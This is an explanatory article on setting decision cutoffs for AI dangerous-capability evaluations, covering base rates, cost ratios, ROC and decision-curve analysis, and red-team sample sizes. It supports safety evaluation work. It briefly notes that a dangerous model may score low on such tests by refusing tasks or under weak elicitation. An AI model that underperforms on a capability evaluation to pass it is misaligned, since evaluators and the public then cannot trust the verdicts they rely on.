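# Setting a decision threshold for dangerous-capability evaluations when scores overlap

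## Declaring a model dangerous from a test score

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model has an ability that could help someone cause severe harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or producing a biological weapon. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and some also bring in outside evaluators. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the practice at Google DeepMind. Evaluators assemble tasks that represent the harmful ability, then try to get the model to score highly on them. A low score supports the argument that the model lacks the ability and needs no special safeguards, while a high score is a reason to add safeguards or restrict access.

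Dangerous-capability evaluations measure what a model can do. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno distinguishes them from alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. He counts even an impressive skill as a dangerous capability only when it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm. For a given test, then, a *dangerous model* is one that has the capability being tested, and a *safe model* is one that lacks it. A model that is safe in this sense may still pose other risks.

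One of Anthropic's concerns is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. No exam can test this directly, so in the report that accompanied its model Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic relied partly on three automated proxies: long tasks in which the model plans the acquisition of a pathogen from start to finish, virology questions that include images, and an exercise in designing DNA fragments that would evade screening by gene synthesis companies. Anthropic regards a score above 0.80 on the long tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87.

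Anthropic concluded that the model might have the capability, though it was hard to be sure, and treated the model as dangerous to be conservative. It therefore applied classifiers that screen conversations in real time, controls on who may be exempt from them, and security measures against theft of the model. Anthropic takes a similar approach to release decisions. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products share one underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos.

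The scores were only part of the evidence. Anthropic calls its automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" and also weighs the judgement of expert panels. Still, anyone who uses a score as evidence has to decide what counts as a high score.

### The capability threshold and the cutoff

The *capability threshold* is the level of ability that matters, and developers usually state it in words. It is easy to confuse with the *cutoff*, written c, the score above which an evaluator declares a model dangerous. Anthropic's CB-1, which describes a model that helps novices build weapons, is a capability threshold. The 0.80 mark on the virology tasks works as a cutoff, although a score above it counts only as one piece of evidence.

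Cybersecurity thresholds have the same structure. OpenAI places a model at its "Critical" level if, for example, the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach this level, and that the company had strengthened its protections accordingly. The wording of the threshold doesn't specify a score on any particular test, so someone has to choose one. Shah and colleagues describe this as a separate step, in which developers map the threshold they have defined to "some concrete, measurable score."

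An evaluation may have no stated rule for turning scores into verdicts. Anthropic has a second biological threshold, CB-2, for models that could replace the scarce specialists needed to develop novel weapons. In November 2026, the company judged that Mythos 5.2 fell short of it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but asked what higher score would have changed the verdict.

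A test score can also be only loosely related to the danger it is meant to measure. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with access to a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as participants with only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed multistage laboratory work. A cutoff based on written protocols could therefore classify a model as dangerous when a cutoff based on laboratory work would not.

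### Overlapping scores and two kinds of error

The scores of safe and dangerous models are likely to overlap, and if they do, no cutoff will separate the two groups perfectly. A safe model can score well because the grading is too generous. Anthropic acknowledges that the automatic grading of its DNA exercise may pass some designs that would not yield a working virus and reject others that are potentially valid. A dangerous model can score badly because it refuses some tasks, or because the *elicitation* (the prompting, tools and training that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do) is weak.

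Suppose an invented test is scored from 0 to 100. Safe models' scores follow a *normal distribution*, a bell-shaped curve, centered on 40, and dangerous models' scores follow one with the same spread centered on 60. A normal distribution is fully described by its mean, where the curve peaks, and its standard deviation, which measures its spread. About 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean. If the standard deviation here is 10, about two thirds of safe models score between 30 and 50, and about two thirds of dangerous models score between 50 and 70. The curves overlap, so some safe models score higher than some dangerous ones. The assumption that both groups' scores are normally distributed is called the *binormal model*. It allows the two spreads to differ, though here they are equal.

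There are four possible outcomes for any cutoff. A dangerous model that scores above the cutoff is a hit, and one that scores at or below it is a miss. A safe model that scores above the cutoff is a false alarm, and one that scores at or below it is a correct rejection. The *miss rate* is the share of dangerous models that are misses, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of safe models that are false alarms. Each rate is calculated within one group, so neither depends on how common dangerous models are.

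With a cutoff of 50, both rates are about 16%. Raising the cutoff reduces false alarms and increases misses, as the figures for the invented test show:

| Cutoff | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of a score exactly at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.3% | 50% | 0.14 |
| 50 | 16% | 16% | 1 |
| 60 | 50% | 2.3% | 7.4 |
| 70 | 84% | 0.1% | 55 |

The *ROC curve*, short for "receiver operating characteristic," graphs this trade-off. It plots the share of dangerous models caught (one minus the miss rate) against the false-alarm rate, with one point for each possible cutoff. The point for a cutoff of 60, for instance, shows a false-alarm rate of 2.3% and 50% of dangerous models caught. The area under the curve, or *AUC*, equals the probability that a randomly drawn dangerous model outscores a randomly drawn safe one. It is 0.5 for a test no better than a coin toss and 1 for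 a test that separates the groups perfectly. The invented test has an AUC of 0.92. Because the AUC summarizes all cutoffs at once, it doesn't show which one to use.

### From a score to a probability of danger

The last column of the table gives the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable a result is from a dangerous model than from a safe one. For a single score, it is the height of the dangerous curve divided by the height of the safe curve at that score. At 50 the curves cross and the ratio is 1, so the score is no evidence either way. At 60 the ratio is 7.4.

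The odds that the model is dangerous also depend on how common dangerous models were to begin with, so they need not be 7.4 to 1. *Prevalence*, written w, is the share of dangerous models in the population that evaluators test. Al-Labadi, Evans and Liang (2022), in *ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence Using the Relative Belief Ratio*, stress that the relevant prevalence in medicine may vary with geography, time and the medical unit. In AI, prevalence could be very different among a leading company's newest systems than among small models in a public repository.

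A *prior* is what the evaluator believes before seeing the score. It can be a single probability that the model is dangerous. If the evaluator knows the prevalence and has no other information about the model, that probability equals the prevalence. If the prevalence is uncertain, the prior is a distribution over its possible values.

*Bayes' rule* combines the prior with the evidence. It is simplest in terms of *odds*, meaning the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. A probability of 5% corresponds to odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The rule is then a single multiplication:

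odds of danger after the score = odds of danger before the score × likelihood ratio

If 5% of models are dangerous, a model that scores 60 on the invented test has a 28% probability of being dangerous (prior odds of 1/19 times a likelihood ratio of 7.4 gives odds of about 0.39). The model is more likely to be safe, even though 60 is the average score of dangerous models. If 50% of models are dangerous, the same score gives a probability of 88%.

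The effect persists with a much better test. Al-Labadi and colleagues consider a diagnostic with a miss rate and a false-alarm rate of 5% each, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.99 under the binormal model with equal spreads. If an evaluator uses it on 2,000 AI models, of which 100 (5%) are dangerous, it will correctly flag 95 of the dangerous models. It will also flag 5% of the 1,900 safe models, which is another 95. Half of the models the evaluator declares dangerous are therefore safe.

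False alarms are a bigger problem at 1% prevalence. Of 2,000 models, 20 are dangerous and 1,980 are safe. The evaluator catches 19 of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 99 of the safe ones, so 84% of the 118 models that score above the cutoff are safe. People who overlook the effect of prevalence commit the base rate fallacy.

A "safe" verdict is far more trustworthy in these cases. At 5% prevalence, only about 0.3% of the models that pass are dangerous, and at 1% prevalence, about 0.05% are. However, dangerous models may not be rare. If 80% of the 2,000 models were dangerous, the same test would miss 80 of them and clear 380 safe ones, so about one in six of the models that passed would be dangerous.

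### Origins in signal detection and medicine

None of this mathematics is specific to AI. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy traces it to two 1954 papers, one by Peterson and colleagues and one by Van Meter and Middleton, which built on statistical decision theory. The original problem was how an observer with noisy evidence should decide whether a signal is present. In a 1966 book, Green and Swets developed the theory of the ideal observer, who makes the best possible use of that evidence. Psychologists used the framework to study hearing and vision, and researchers later extended it to screening baggage and reading mammograms. In medicine, *sensitivity* is one minus the miss rate, and *specificity* is one minus the false-alarm rate.

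The main contribution of signal detection theory was to separate how well the evidence distinguishes the two cases from how readily the observer says "yes." That readiness depends on the prior probability of each case and on how harmful each kind of error is, and these can favor different cutoffs. In Landy's example of an airport screener, bombs are very rare, which favors a high cutoff, but missing one could be disastrous, which favors a low one. He cites evidence that people choose cutoffs poorly when one case is much more common than the other, which is a good reason to calculate the cutoff instead of relying on instinct.

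For medical tests, Al-Labadi and colleagues assume a "gold standard," a more difficult procedure that establishes for certain who has the disease. AI evaluation has no equivalent procedure for establishing whether a model would enable a catastrophe. The closest substitutes are expert judgement and trials in which people attempt parts of a dangerous task with the model's help.

### Whether to use the score at all

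An evaluator can always use a *blanket rule*, which declares every model dangerous or every model safe, whatever its score. Such a rule can make as few errors as testing, or fewer. In the example with 5% prevalence, testing produces 100 errors among 2,000 models (5 misses and 95 false alarms), and declaring every model safe also produces 100. At 1% prevalence, testing still produces 100 errors, but declaring every model safe produces only 20.

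A different cutoff might do better, and counting errors is a poor way to compare cutoffs when a miss is much more harmful than a false alarm. The *cost ratio*, R, is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. Multiplying the prior odds that a model is dangerous, w/(1−w), by R gives the *effective odds*, Ω = R·w/(1−w), which account for this difference in harm. A *useful cutoff* has a lower expected cost than either declaring every model dangerous or declaring none, by enough to justify the testing.

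Even a test that looks excellent may have no cutoff that improves on declaring every model safe. Al-Labadi and colleagues construct a diagnostic with an AUC of 0.99. In their example, translated to AI models, a dangerous model's score is distributed like the highest of 99 scores drawn from safe models. If both errors count equally and prevalence is 2.5%, the best cutoff catches 61% of dangerous models with a false-alarm rate of about 0.9%. If prevalence is instead 1%, the best policy is to declare every model safe. The likelihood ratio never exceeds 99 and the prior odds are 1 to 99, so even the highest possible score cannot make danger more likely than not.

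The two cases use the same test and differ only in prevalence, which few evaluators could claim to know precisely enough to tell the cases apart. Anyone setting a cutoff therefore has to decide whether any cutoff is better than ignoring the score, and which prior should determine the cutoff.

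## How the best cutoff is calculated and when it is worth using

An evaluator can compare a cutoff with the two blanket rules by calculating what each would cost on average. If a share w of the models are dangerous, the expected cost per model is

w × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − w) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

To choose a cutoff, the evaluator only needs to know how this cost changes from one cutoff to another. Dividing it by (1 − w) × cost of a false alarm, which is the same for every cutoff, gives a simpler expression:

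relative cost = Ω × miss rate + false-alarm rate

Here Ω is the effective odds, R·w/(1 − w). An evaluator who declares every model safe misses all the dangerous ones and raises no false alarms, so the relative cost is Ω. Declaring every model dangerous has a relative cost of 1. Without a test, declaring every model safe has the lower relative cost when Ω is below 1, and declaring every model dangerous has the lower relative cost when Ω is above 1.

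### Measuring the cost of an error

In R, the cost of a miss is how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to catch it, and the cost of a false alarm is how much worse it is to flag a safe model than to clear it.

Subtracting the costs of correct decisions can change R considerably. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) uses an example from a 1991 study of screening for lead poisoning. A missed case cost $6,159 on average and a detected case cost $4,361, so missing a case added $1,798. A false positive cost $168 and a correct negative cost $63, so a false positive added $105. The cost ratio R is therefore about 17. Dividing $6,159 by $168 would give 37, more than twice the correct figure.

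Kaivanto and Steel add that a missed diagnosis does little harm when no effective treatment exists. Similarly, if a developer's safeguards would barely reduce the harm from a dangerous model, detecting it achieves little, and R is smaller than one would expect from the scale of the harm.

### Where the best cutoff lies

If an evaluator raises the cutoff slightly, some dangerous models that scored just above it become misses, and some safe models stop being false alarms. At the best cutoff, the harm from the extra misses exactly equals the harm avoided by having fewer false alarms.

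To make this precise, let f_D(c) and f_S(c) be the heights of the dangerous and safe curves at the cutoff. As c rises, the miss rate grows at the rate f_D(c) and the false-alarm rate shrinks at the rate f_S(c). The derivative of the relative cost is therefore Ω·f_D(c) − f_S(c), and setting it to zero gives

f_D(c) / f_S(c) = 1/Ω

The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio of a score exactly at the cutoff. If the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the score, at most one cutoff satisfies the equation, and if one does, it has the lowest loss of any cutoff.

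The condition can also be stated as a probability. Multiplying the prior odds by a likelihood ratio of 1/Ω gives odds of 1/R, so the evaluator should declare a model dangerous whenever its probability of being dangerous, given its score, exceeds the *threshold probability*, 1/(1 + R). If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold probability is 10%. On the ROC curve, the best cutoff is the point where the slope equals 1/Ω, as *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) shows for medical predictions.

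The same rule works for evidence other than a score. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to red teaming, in which testers try to get harmful outputs from a model. Suppose the testers send many prompts and see no harmful output. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds are even, Ω is 100. Deployment is then justified only if an unacceptably risky model is at most a hundredth as likely as an acceptable one to produce this result.

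Whether testers can meet this standard depends on how rare the harmful outputs are. Kaur compares a risky model with an acceptable one that produces harmful outputs half as often. If the risky model produces them on 1% of prompts, 915 prompts in a row without a harmful output are enough. If it produces them on 0.01% of prompts, testers need 92,097. Testers need far fewer attempts when they use a method that better separates the two models. If a campaign by skilled testers has a 90% chance of success against a risky model and a 10% chance against an acceptable one, three independent failed campaigns are enough.

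### The cutoff when spreads are equal

Under the binormal model with equal spreads, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio increases in a straight line with the score. It is zero at the midpoint between the two means, where the curves cross:

ln(likelihood ratio) = (difference of means / σ²) × (score − midpoint)

Here σ is the standard deviation of each group. Setting the left-hand side to ln(1/Ω) and solving for the score gives the best cutoff:

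c = midpoint + (σ² / difference of means) × ln(1/Ω)

Al-Labadi and colleagues derive this formula for the case where both kinds of error are equally bad, and prove that a finite best cutoff exists whenever the dangerous group has the higher mean. Kaivanto and Steel give a version that accounts for how bad each kind of error is.

The invented test with means of 40 and 60 separated the two groups by two standard deviations, which is good by the standards of other fields. Scurich, John and Burns report in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* that common diagnostic tests typically separate groups by one to two standard deviations. Published estimates are about 2 for the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, 1 for tornado forecasts, and 0.6 to 0.8 for a US Navy test that predicts success on the job.

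A weaker test might still give safe models an average score of 40 but dangerous ones an average of only 50, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. The AUC is then 0.76. The midpoint is 45 and σ² divided by the difference between the means is 10, so c = 45 + 10·ln(1/Ω).

If half of the models are dangerous and both errors are equally bad, Ω is 1 and the best cutoff is 45. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate are both 31%, so the evaluator misclassifies 31% of models. Declaring every model safe, or every model dangerous, would misclassify 50%.

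If only 10% of models are dangerous, Ω falls to 1/9 and the best cutoff rises to 67. Very few models of either kind score that high. Among 100,000 models, the evaluator catches about 448 of the 10,000 dangerous ones and wrongly flags 315 safe ones. The miss rate is 95.5%, and the total error is 9.87%, compared with 10% for declaring every model safe.

Suppose instead that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. With 10% prevalence, Ω returns to 1 and the best cutoff to 45. The evaluator now makes many more errors, about 31,000 among the 100,000 models, but only 3,085 of them are misses. If each miss counts as nine false alarms, the weighted total of errors is 38% lower than under either blanket rule.

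The best cutoff for this test and its advantage over the cheaper blanket rule depend on Ω as follows:

| Effective odds (Ω) | Best cutoff | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Saving over the cheaper blanket rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 67 | 95.5% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| 1/3 | 56 | 73% | 5.5% | 11% |
| 1 | 45 | 31% | 31% | 38% |
| 3 | 34 | 5.5% | 73% | 11% |
| 9 | 23 | 0.3% | 95.5% | 1.3% |

The test is most valuable when Ω is close to 1, because an evaluator without a test would then be most unsure what to do. When Ω is 9, the evaluator flags nearly every model anyway, and when Ω is 1/9, the evaluator flags almost none.

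A better test is worth using over a wider range of Ω. For a test with means of 40 and 60 and Ω at 1/9, the best cutoff is 61 and the saving is 30%. A tenfold increase in Ω lowers the best cutoff by 23 points on the weaker test but by only 11.5 points on the better one, so a mistake about prevalence or costs does less harm with the better test.

Kaivanto and Steel show how far prevalence alone can move the cutoff. They use a cost ratio of 400 for tuberculosis, estimated by an American author in 1971, and assume a test with the same separation as the weaker one here. At the US prevalence of 0.05%, the best cutoff catches only about 14% of cases, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%. At the 0.87% prevalence in Zambia's Lusaka province, the best cutoff catches 96% of cases but wrongly flags 78% of healthy people. They kept the cost ratio the same in both places to isolate the effect of prevalence,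 although the real costs would probably differ.

### When a cutoff beats both blanket rules

An evaluator may have to use a cutoff that someone else has chosen, or may have chosen one using the wrong prior. To be worth using, the cutoff must have a relative cost below both Ω and 1. Rearranging these two conditions gives a range for Ω:

false-alarm rate / (1 − miss rate) < Ω < (1 − false-alarm rate) / miss rate

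The evaluator would do better to declare every model safe if Ω is below this range, and every model dangerous if Ω is above it. The limits depend on how much evidence a verdict provides. A score above the cutoff multiplies the odds of danger by (1 − miss rate) / false-alarm rate. If Ω is below the lower limit, this increase still leaves the effective odds under 1, so a high score shouldn't change the decision. If Ω is above the upper limit, a low score is too weak as evidence to clear a model.

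With the weaker test, a cutoff of 45 is useful when Ω is between 0.45 and 2.24. If both errors are equally bad, this means a prevalence between 31% and 69%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it means a prevalence between 4.7% and 20%. If both errors are equally bad and prevalence is 10%, an evaluator who used the cutoff would misclassify 31% of models, about three times as many as if they ignored the scores.

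Rousson and Zumbrunn found a similar effect in records of 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study, which they used to predict death from coronary heart disease within 30 years. Their fuller model, which included age and blood pressure, outperformed both treating everyone and treating no one for threshold probabilities between about 15% and 50%. They then fixed the cutoff at a predicted risk of 30.6%, which maximized a standard measure of accuracy that doesn't account for prevalence or the harm from each type of error. As the threshold probability moved away from 30.6%, the fixed cutoff quickly became worse than one of the two blanket rules.

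Each cutoff is useful only for a certain range of Ω. On the weaker test, a cutoff of 67 is useful when Ω is between 0.08 and 1.04. When the spreads are equal, every positive value of Ω falls within the useful range of at least one cutoff, so some cutoff always has at least a slight advantage. When the spreads are unequal, there can be values of Ω for which no cutoff is useful.

### Testing thresholds in medicine

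Doctors have used this range since 1980, in the form of probabilities. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) shows that a test is worth running only if the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Below the *testing threshold*, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and above the *test-treatment threshold*, the doctor should treat without testing. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023), a review of how doctors decide whether to treat tuberculosis, gives both thresholds in terms of sensitivity and specificity. Converting these probabilities to odds and multiplying by R gives the two limits for Ω above.

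The same test can be useful over very different ranges of probability for different patients. One study in the review presented doctors with hypothetical patients who had HIV and possible tuberculosis. For a hospital patient in unstable condition, the doctors' choices implied that they would treat once the probability of tuberculosis reached 3.4%, so a molecular test was worth running if the initial probability was between 0.08% and 23%. For a stable hospital patient, they would treat only at about 80%, and the test was worth running between 8.2% and 97%. Both ranges correspond to Ω between roughly 0.02 and 8. They differ because the cost ratio is about 28 for the unstable patient and about a quarter for the stable one.

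These thresholds assume that the test has one fixed cutoff. Mungan points out in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the best cutoff for a continuous score depends on the prior, so doctors who hold it fixed will calculate too narrow a range of priors for which testing is worthwhile and will test too rarely. The size of this bias depends on how good the test is. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous and both kinds of error are equally bad. On the better of the two invented tests, a cutoff fixed at the midpoint of 50 gives an error rate of 16%, so an evaluator would abandon the test and declare every model safe, which gives an error rate of 10%. Moving the cutoff to 61 would have reduced the error rate to 7%. On the weaker test, moving the cutoff would have been almost no better than declaring every model safe.

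### Decision curves and the cost of testing

An evaluator who is unsure of the cost ratio can check how a test performs over a range of values. *Decision curve analysis* does this by plotting the *net benefit* of a test against the threshold probability, alongside the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give a formula that, in the terms used here, is

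net benefit = w × (1 − miss rate) − (1 − w) × false-alarm rate / R

Net benefit is measured in correctly identified cases per person tested. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero. The cutoff with the highest net benefit also has the lowest relative cost.

Vickers and colleagues give the example of men who may need a prostate biopsy, 10% of whom have high-grade cancer. A doctor who would do up to 10 biopsies to find one such cancer treats missing a cancer as nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. Biopsying everyone then has a net benefit of zero, the same as biopsying no one. A hypothetical test that catches 40% of cancers with a false-alarm rate of 10% has a net benefit of 0.03, equivalent to finding three cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies.

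Prevalence and the cost ratio are the same here as in the AI example, which has a cutoff of 45. That cutoff has a net benefit of 0.038. Using it instead of declaring every model dangerous is equivalent to avoiding 34 false alarms per 100 models without missing any dangerous ones.

*Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* also uses this approach to judge machine-learning classifiers that screen for opioid misuse. It considers threshold probabilities from 5% to 50%, which correspond to cost ratios from 19 down to 1. A classifier counts as clinically valuable at a given threshold only if its net benefit is higher than that of flagging everyone and that of flagging no one.

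None of these comparisons accounts for the burden of testing, which for a dangerous-capability evaluation could include staff time, computing power and a delay to the model's release. De Rooij and colleagues note that a costly or harmful test may not be worth running even when the probability of disease lies between the two testing thresholds, particularly if it is just above the lower one.

Vickers and colleagues describe a simple way to account for the burden of testing. The evaluator imagines that the test is perfect and asks how many models it would be worth testing to find one dangerous model. The evaluator then subtracts the reciprocal of that number from the net benefit. If the answer is 200, for example, the evaluator subtracts 0.005 per model.

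For the weaker test at 10% prevalence, the best cutoff has a net benefit of 0.038 when a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, well above a testing cost of 0.005. When the two errors are equally bad, the best cutoff is 67 and its net benefit is only 0.0013. That cutoff still beats both blanket rules, but by less than the testing cost, so the evaluator would do better to skip the test and declare every model safe. If the developer has to run the test for another reason, the testing cost no longer affects the choice, and even a small improvement makes the cutoff worth using.

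### Why a high AUC is not enough

The AUC tends to overstate accuracy when it is used to decide whether a test is good enough. Parodi, Verda and colleagues (2022), in *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve*, show that, with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, the share a doctor can classify correctly at the most accurate cutoff is never higher than the AUC. For one hormone test, the AUC was 0.92 but the accuracy was 83.5%. The weaker invented test has an AUC of 0.76 and an accuracy of 69% at its best cutoff for equal groups.

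You can't tell from the AUC whether the test is useful at a particular value of Ω. In Al-Labadi and colleagues' example with an AUC of 0.99, the likelihood ratio at a cutoff is 99 × F^98, where F is the share of safe models that score at or below that cutoff. This ratio never exceeds 99, and it must equal 1/Ω at the best cutoff, so a useful cutoff exists only if Ω is greater than 1/99.

If both kinds of error are equally bad, the test is therefore useless at 1% prevalence, where Ω is exactly 1/99. At 2.5% prevalence, Ω is 1/39. The best cutoff then reduces the error rate from 2.5% to 1.9%, but 38% of the models it flags are safe.

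Two tests with an AUC of 0.99 can differ greatly in value at the same prevalence, because very high scores can be much stronger evidence of danger on one than on the other. Under the binormal model with equal spreads, an AUC of 0.99 requires a separation of about 3.3 standard deviations. At 1% prevalence and equal costs, the best cutoff on such a test would reduce the error rate from 1% to 0.52%.

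Improving a test doesn't necessarily reduce both kinds of error either. Kaivanto and Steel find that, as the AUC rises from a low level, one of the error rates at the best cutoff may increase. At 10% prevalence and equal costs, moving from the weaker invented test to the better one raises the false-alarm rate from 0.3% to 1.8%. Scores on the weaker test so seldom justify flagging a model that false alarms are rare. With the better test, the evaluator flags more models, both with and without the capability, and the miss rate falls from 95.5% to 54%.

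### Whether costs belong in the cutoff

Al-Labadi and colleagues leave costs out of their calculations, arguing that costs are often hard to quantify and that statisticians should report the evidence separately from economic or social considerations. In their approach, the statistician estimates the error rates at a cutoff and the user decides whether those rates are acceptable, possibly without putting numbers on the costs. An earlier version of their work, *ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence* (Al Labadi, Evans and Liang, 2021), cites an opposing argument, Hand's 2009 criticism that using the AUC involves unrealistic assumptions about costs.

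Kaivanto and Steel include both costs and prevalence in the cutoff. Their paper is part of a philosophical debate about *inductive risk*, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In 1953, Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgements, because how sure they need to be depends on "how serious a mistake would be." Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should only report how probable hypotheses are, not accept or reject them. Kaivanto and Steel assume that values should influence the decision and show how to calculate the resulting cutoff, without trying to settle this disagreement.

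Al-Labadi and colleagues' position is close to Jeffrey's. It works well if the evaluator publishes error rates for many cutoffs, because a developer or regulator can then apply its own estimate of R. It is harder to defend when the evaluator recommends a single cutoff. Al-Labadi and colleagues define the best cutoff as the one with the lowest total error rate, which amounts to setting R to 1. Their example has the same separation as the weaker test here and a prevalence of 40%. On the scale used here, their cutoff is 49, with a miss rate of 46% and a false-alarm rate of 18%. If a miss were only one and a half times as bad as a false alarm, the best cutoff would be 45 and the miss rate would fall to 31%. A user who saw only the error rates at 49 could reject the test without realizing that a better cutoff existed.

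The result at 1% prevalence in the AUC example also depends on treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is about 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm, Ω rises from 1/99 to about 1/39, and the cutoff that was best at 2.5% prevalence is best again. Calling a test of catastrophic capabilities useless based on total error would be misleading, since a miss could be far worse than a false alarm.

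Evaluators can fix one of the error rates instead of stating how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but their choice still implies a ratio. Kaivanto and Steel use the formula in reverse to find the values implied by the convention of accepting a 5% false-alarm rate in scientific research. The same method works for AI evaluations. Suppose a developer using the weaker test insists on catching 95% of dangerous models. The cutoff must then be about 34, which also flags 74% of safe models. This cutoff is best only if Ω is about 3.1. At 10% prevalence, the developer is implicitly treating a miss as 28 times as bad as a false alarm, and at 1% prevalence, as 311 times as bad.

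Kaivanto and Steel also argue that when dangerous cases are rare enough, any finite change in the costs has a negligible effect. This is true of the error rates if the cost ratio stays within ordinary limits. However, prevalence odds and the cost ratio enter Ω in the same way, so an extreme cost ratio can offset an extreme prevalence. If one model in 1,000 is dangerous and a miss is 999 times as costly as a false alarm, Ω is 1. The rarity of dangerous models is therefore not enough reason for a developer to disregard how severe a catastrophe could be.

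The best cutoff also depends on whose losses the evaluator counts. A false alarm mostly harms the developer and its customers, while the public would bear much of the harm from a miss, so a developer that considered only its own losses would set the cutoff too high. Kaivanto and Steel raise a related concern about medicine, where using the general population's cutoff for a high-prevalence group, such as prisoners at risk of tuberculosis, can amount to placing a lower value on their lives. Similarly, if an AI evaluator chose a cutoff of 45 for a group of models with 10% prevalence and kept it for a group with 50% prevalence, they would implicitly be treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm in the first group but only equally bad in the second.

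## When unequal spread leaves no useful cutoff

When the two groups have equal spreads, some cutoff always does at least slightly better than both blanket rules, because a high or low enough score can be arbitrarily strong evidence.

When the scores of safe and dangerous models have unequal spreads, a higher score is not always stronger evidence of danger. A score far from both means, in either direction, is more likely to come from the group that varies more. If safe models vary more, extremely high scores are more typical of safe models than of dangerous ones, which limits how strong the evidence of danger from any score can be. If dangerous models vary more, extremely low scores are more typical of dangerous models, which limits how strong the evidence of safety can be.

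### The existence condition

Let μ_D and σ_D be the mean and standard deviation of dangerous models' scores, and μ_S and σ_S those of safe models' scores. Under the binormal model, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at a score x is

ln(σ_S/σ_D) + (x − μ_S)²/(2σ_S²) − (x − μ_D)²/(2σ_D²)

At the best cutoff, the likelihood ratio equals 1/Ω. Setting the expression above equal to ln(1/Ω) and collecting terms gives a quadratic equation:

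(1/σ_D² − 1/σ_S²)·x² − 2(μ_D/σ_D² − μ_S/σ_S²)·x + μ_D²/σ_D² − μ_S²/σ_S² + 2·ln(σ_D/(σ_S·Ω)) = 0

If the spreads are equal, the x² term vanishes and the solution is the formula for equal spreads. Otherwise, the equation has real solutions only if

K = (μ_D − μ_S)² + 2(σ_D² − σ_S²)·ln(σ_D/(σ_S·Ω)) ≥ 0

Al-Labadi and colleagues derive this condition for equally bad errors, in which case 1/Ω is simply (1 − w)/w. When it holds, their formula for the cutoff is

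c = (σ_S²·μ_D − σ_D²·μ_S − σ_S·σ_D·√K) / (σ_S² − σ_D²)

A quadratic usually has two solutions. This formula gives the one where the expected cost is at a local minimum, rather than the one where it is at a local maximum.

The condition is easier to interpret as a limit on the strength of evidence. With unequal spreads, the likelihood ratio has a single turning point, at a score of (σ_S²·μ_D − σ_D²·μ_S)/(σ_S² − σ_D²). The evidence there has a strength of

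M = (larger σ / smaller σ) × exp[(μ_D − μ_S)² / (2·|σ_S² − σ_D²|)]

If safe models' scores vary more, no score favors danger by more than M to 1, and the condition becomes Ω ≥ 1/M. If dangerous models' scores vary more, no score favors safety by more than M to 1, and it becomes Ω ≤ M.

### When safe models vary more

In an example from Al-Labadi and colleagues, converted to the scale used here, safe models average 40 with a standard deviation of 15, and dangerous models average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. This matches the weaker invented test except that the safe group's scores are more spread out, which lowers the AUC from 0.76 to 0.71. The example treats both kinds of error as equally bad.

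The likelihood ratio peaks at 2.24, at a score of 58. A score of 65 is weaker evidence of danger, with a ratio of 1.95, and scores above 75 are evidence of safety. To flag a model, the evaluator needs a likelihood ratio of at least (1 − w)/w, where w is the prevalence of dangerous models. This minimum is 2.24 when prevalence is 30.9%. At that prevalence or lower, no score justifies declaring a model dangerous.

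The condition is necessary for a finite best cutoff to exist but does not guarantee one, although Al-Labadi and colleagues state that it does. Suppose prevalence is 32%. Then Ω is 0.47 and K is 12.9, so the condition holds and the formula gives a cutoff of 53.7. An evaluator who used this cutoff would miss 64% of dangerous models and flag 18% of safe ones. The total error rate would be 32.9%, which is higher than the 32.0% from declaring every model safe.

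This happens because the error rate falls twice as the cutoff rises. It starts at 68%, when the evaluator flags everything, and falls to 32.9% at a cutoff of 53.7. It then climbs to 33.2% at 62.3 before falling again toward 32.0%, the rate when the evaluator flags nothing. The formula finds the cutoff of 53.7, but flagging nothing gives a lower error rate.

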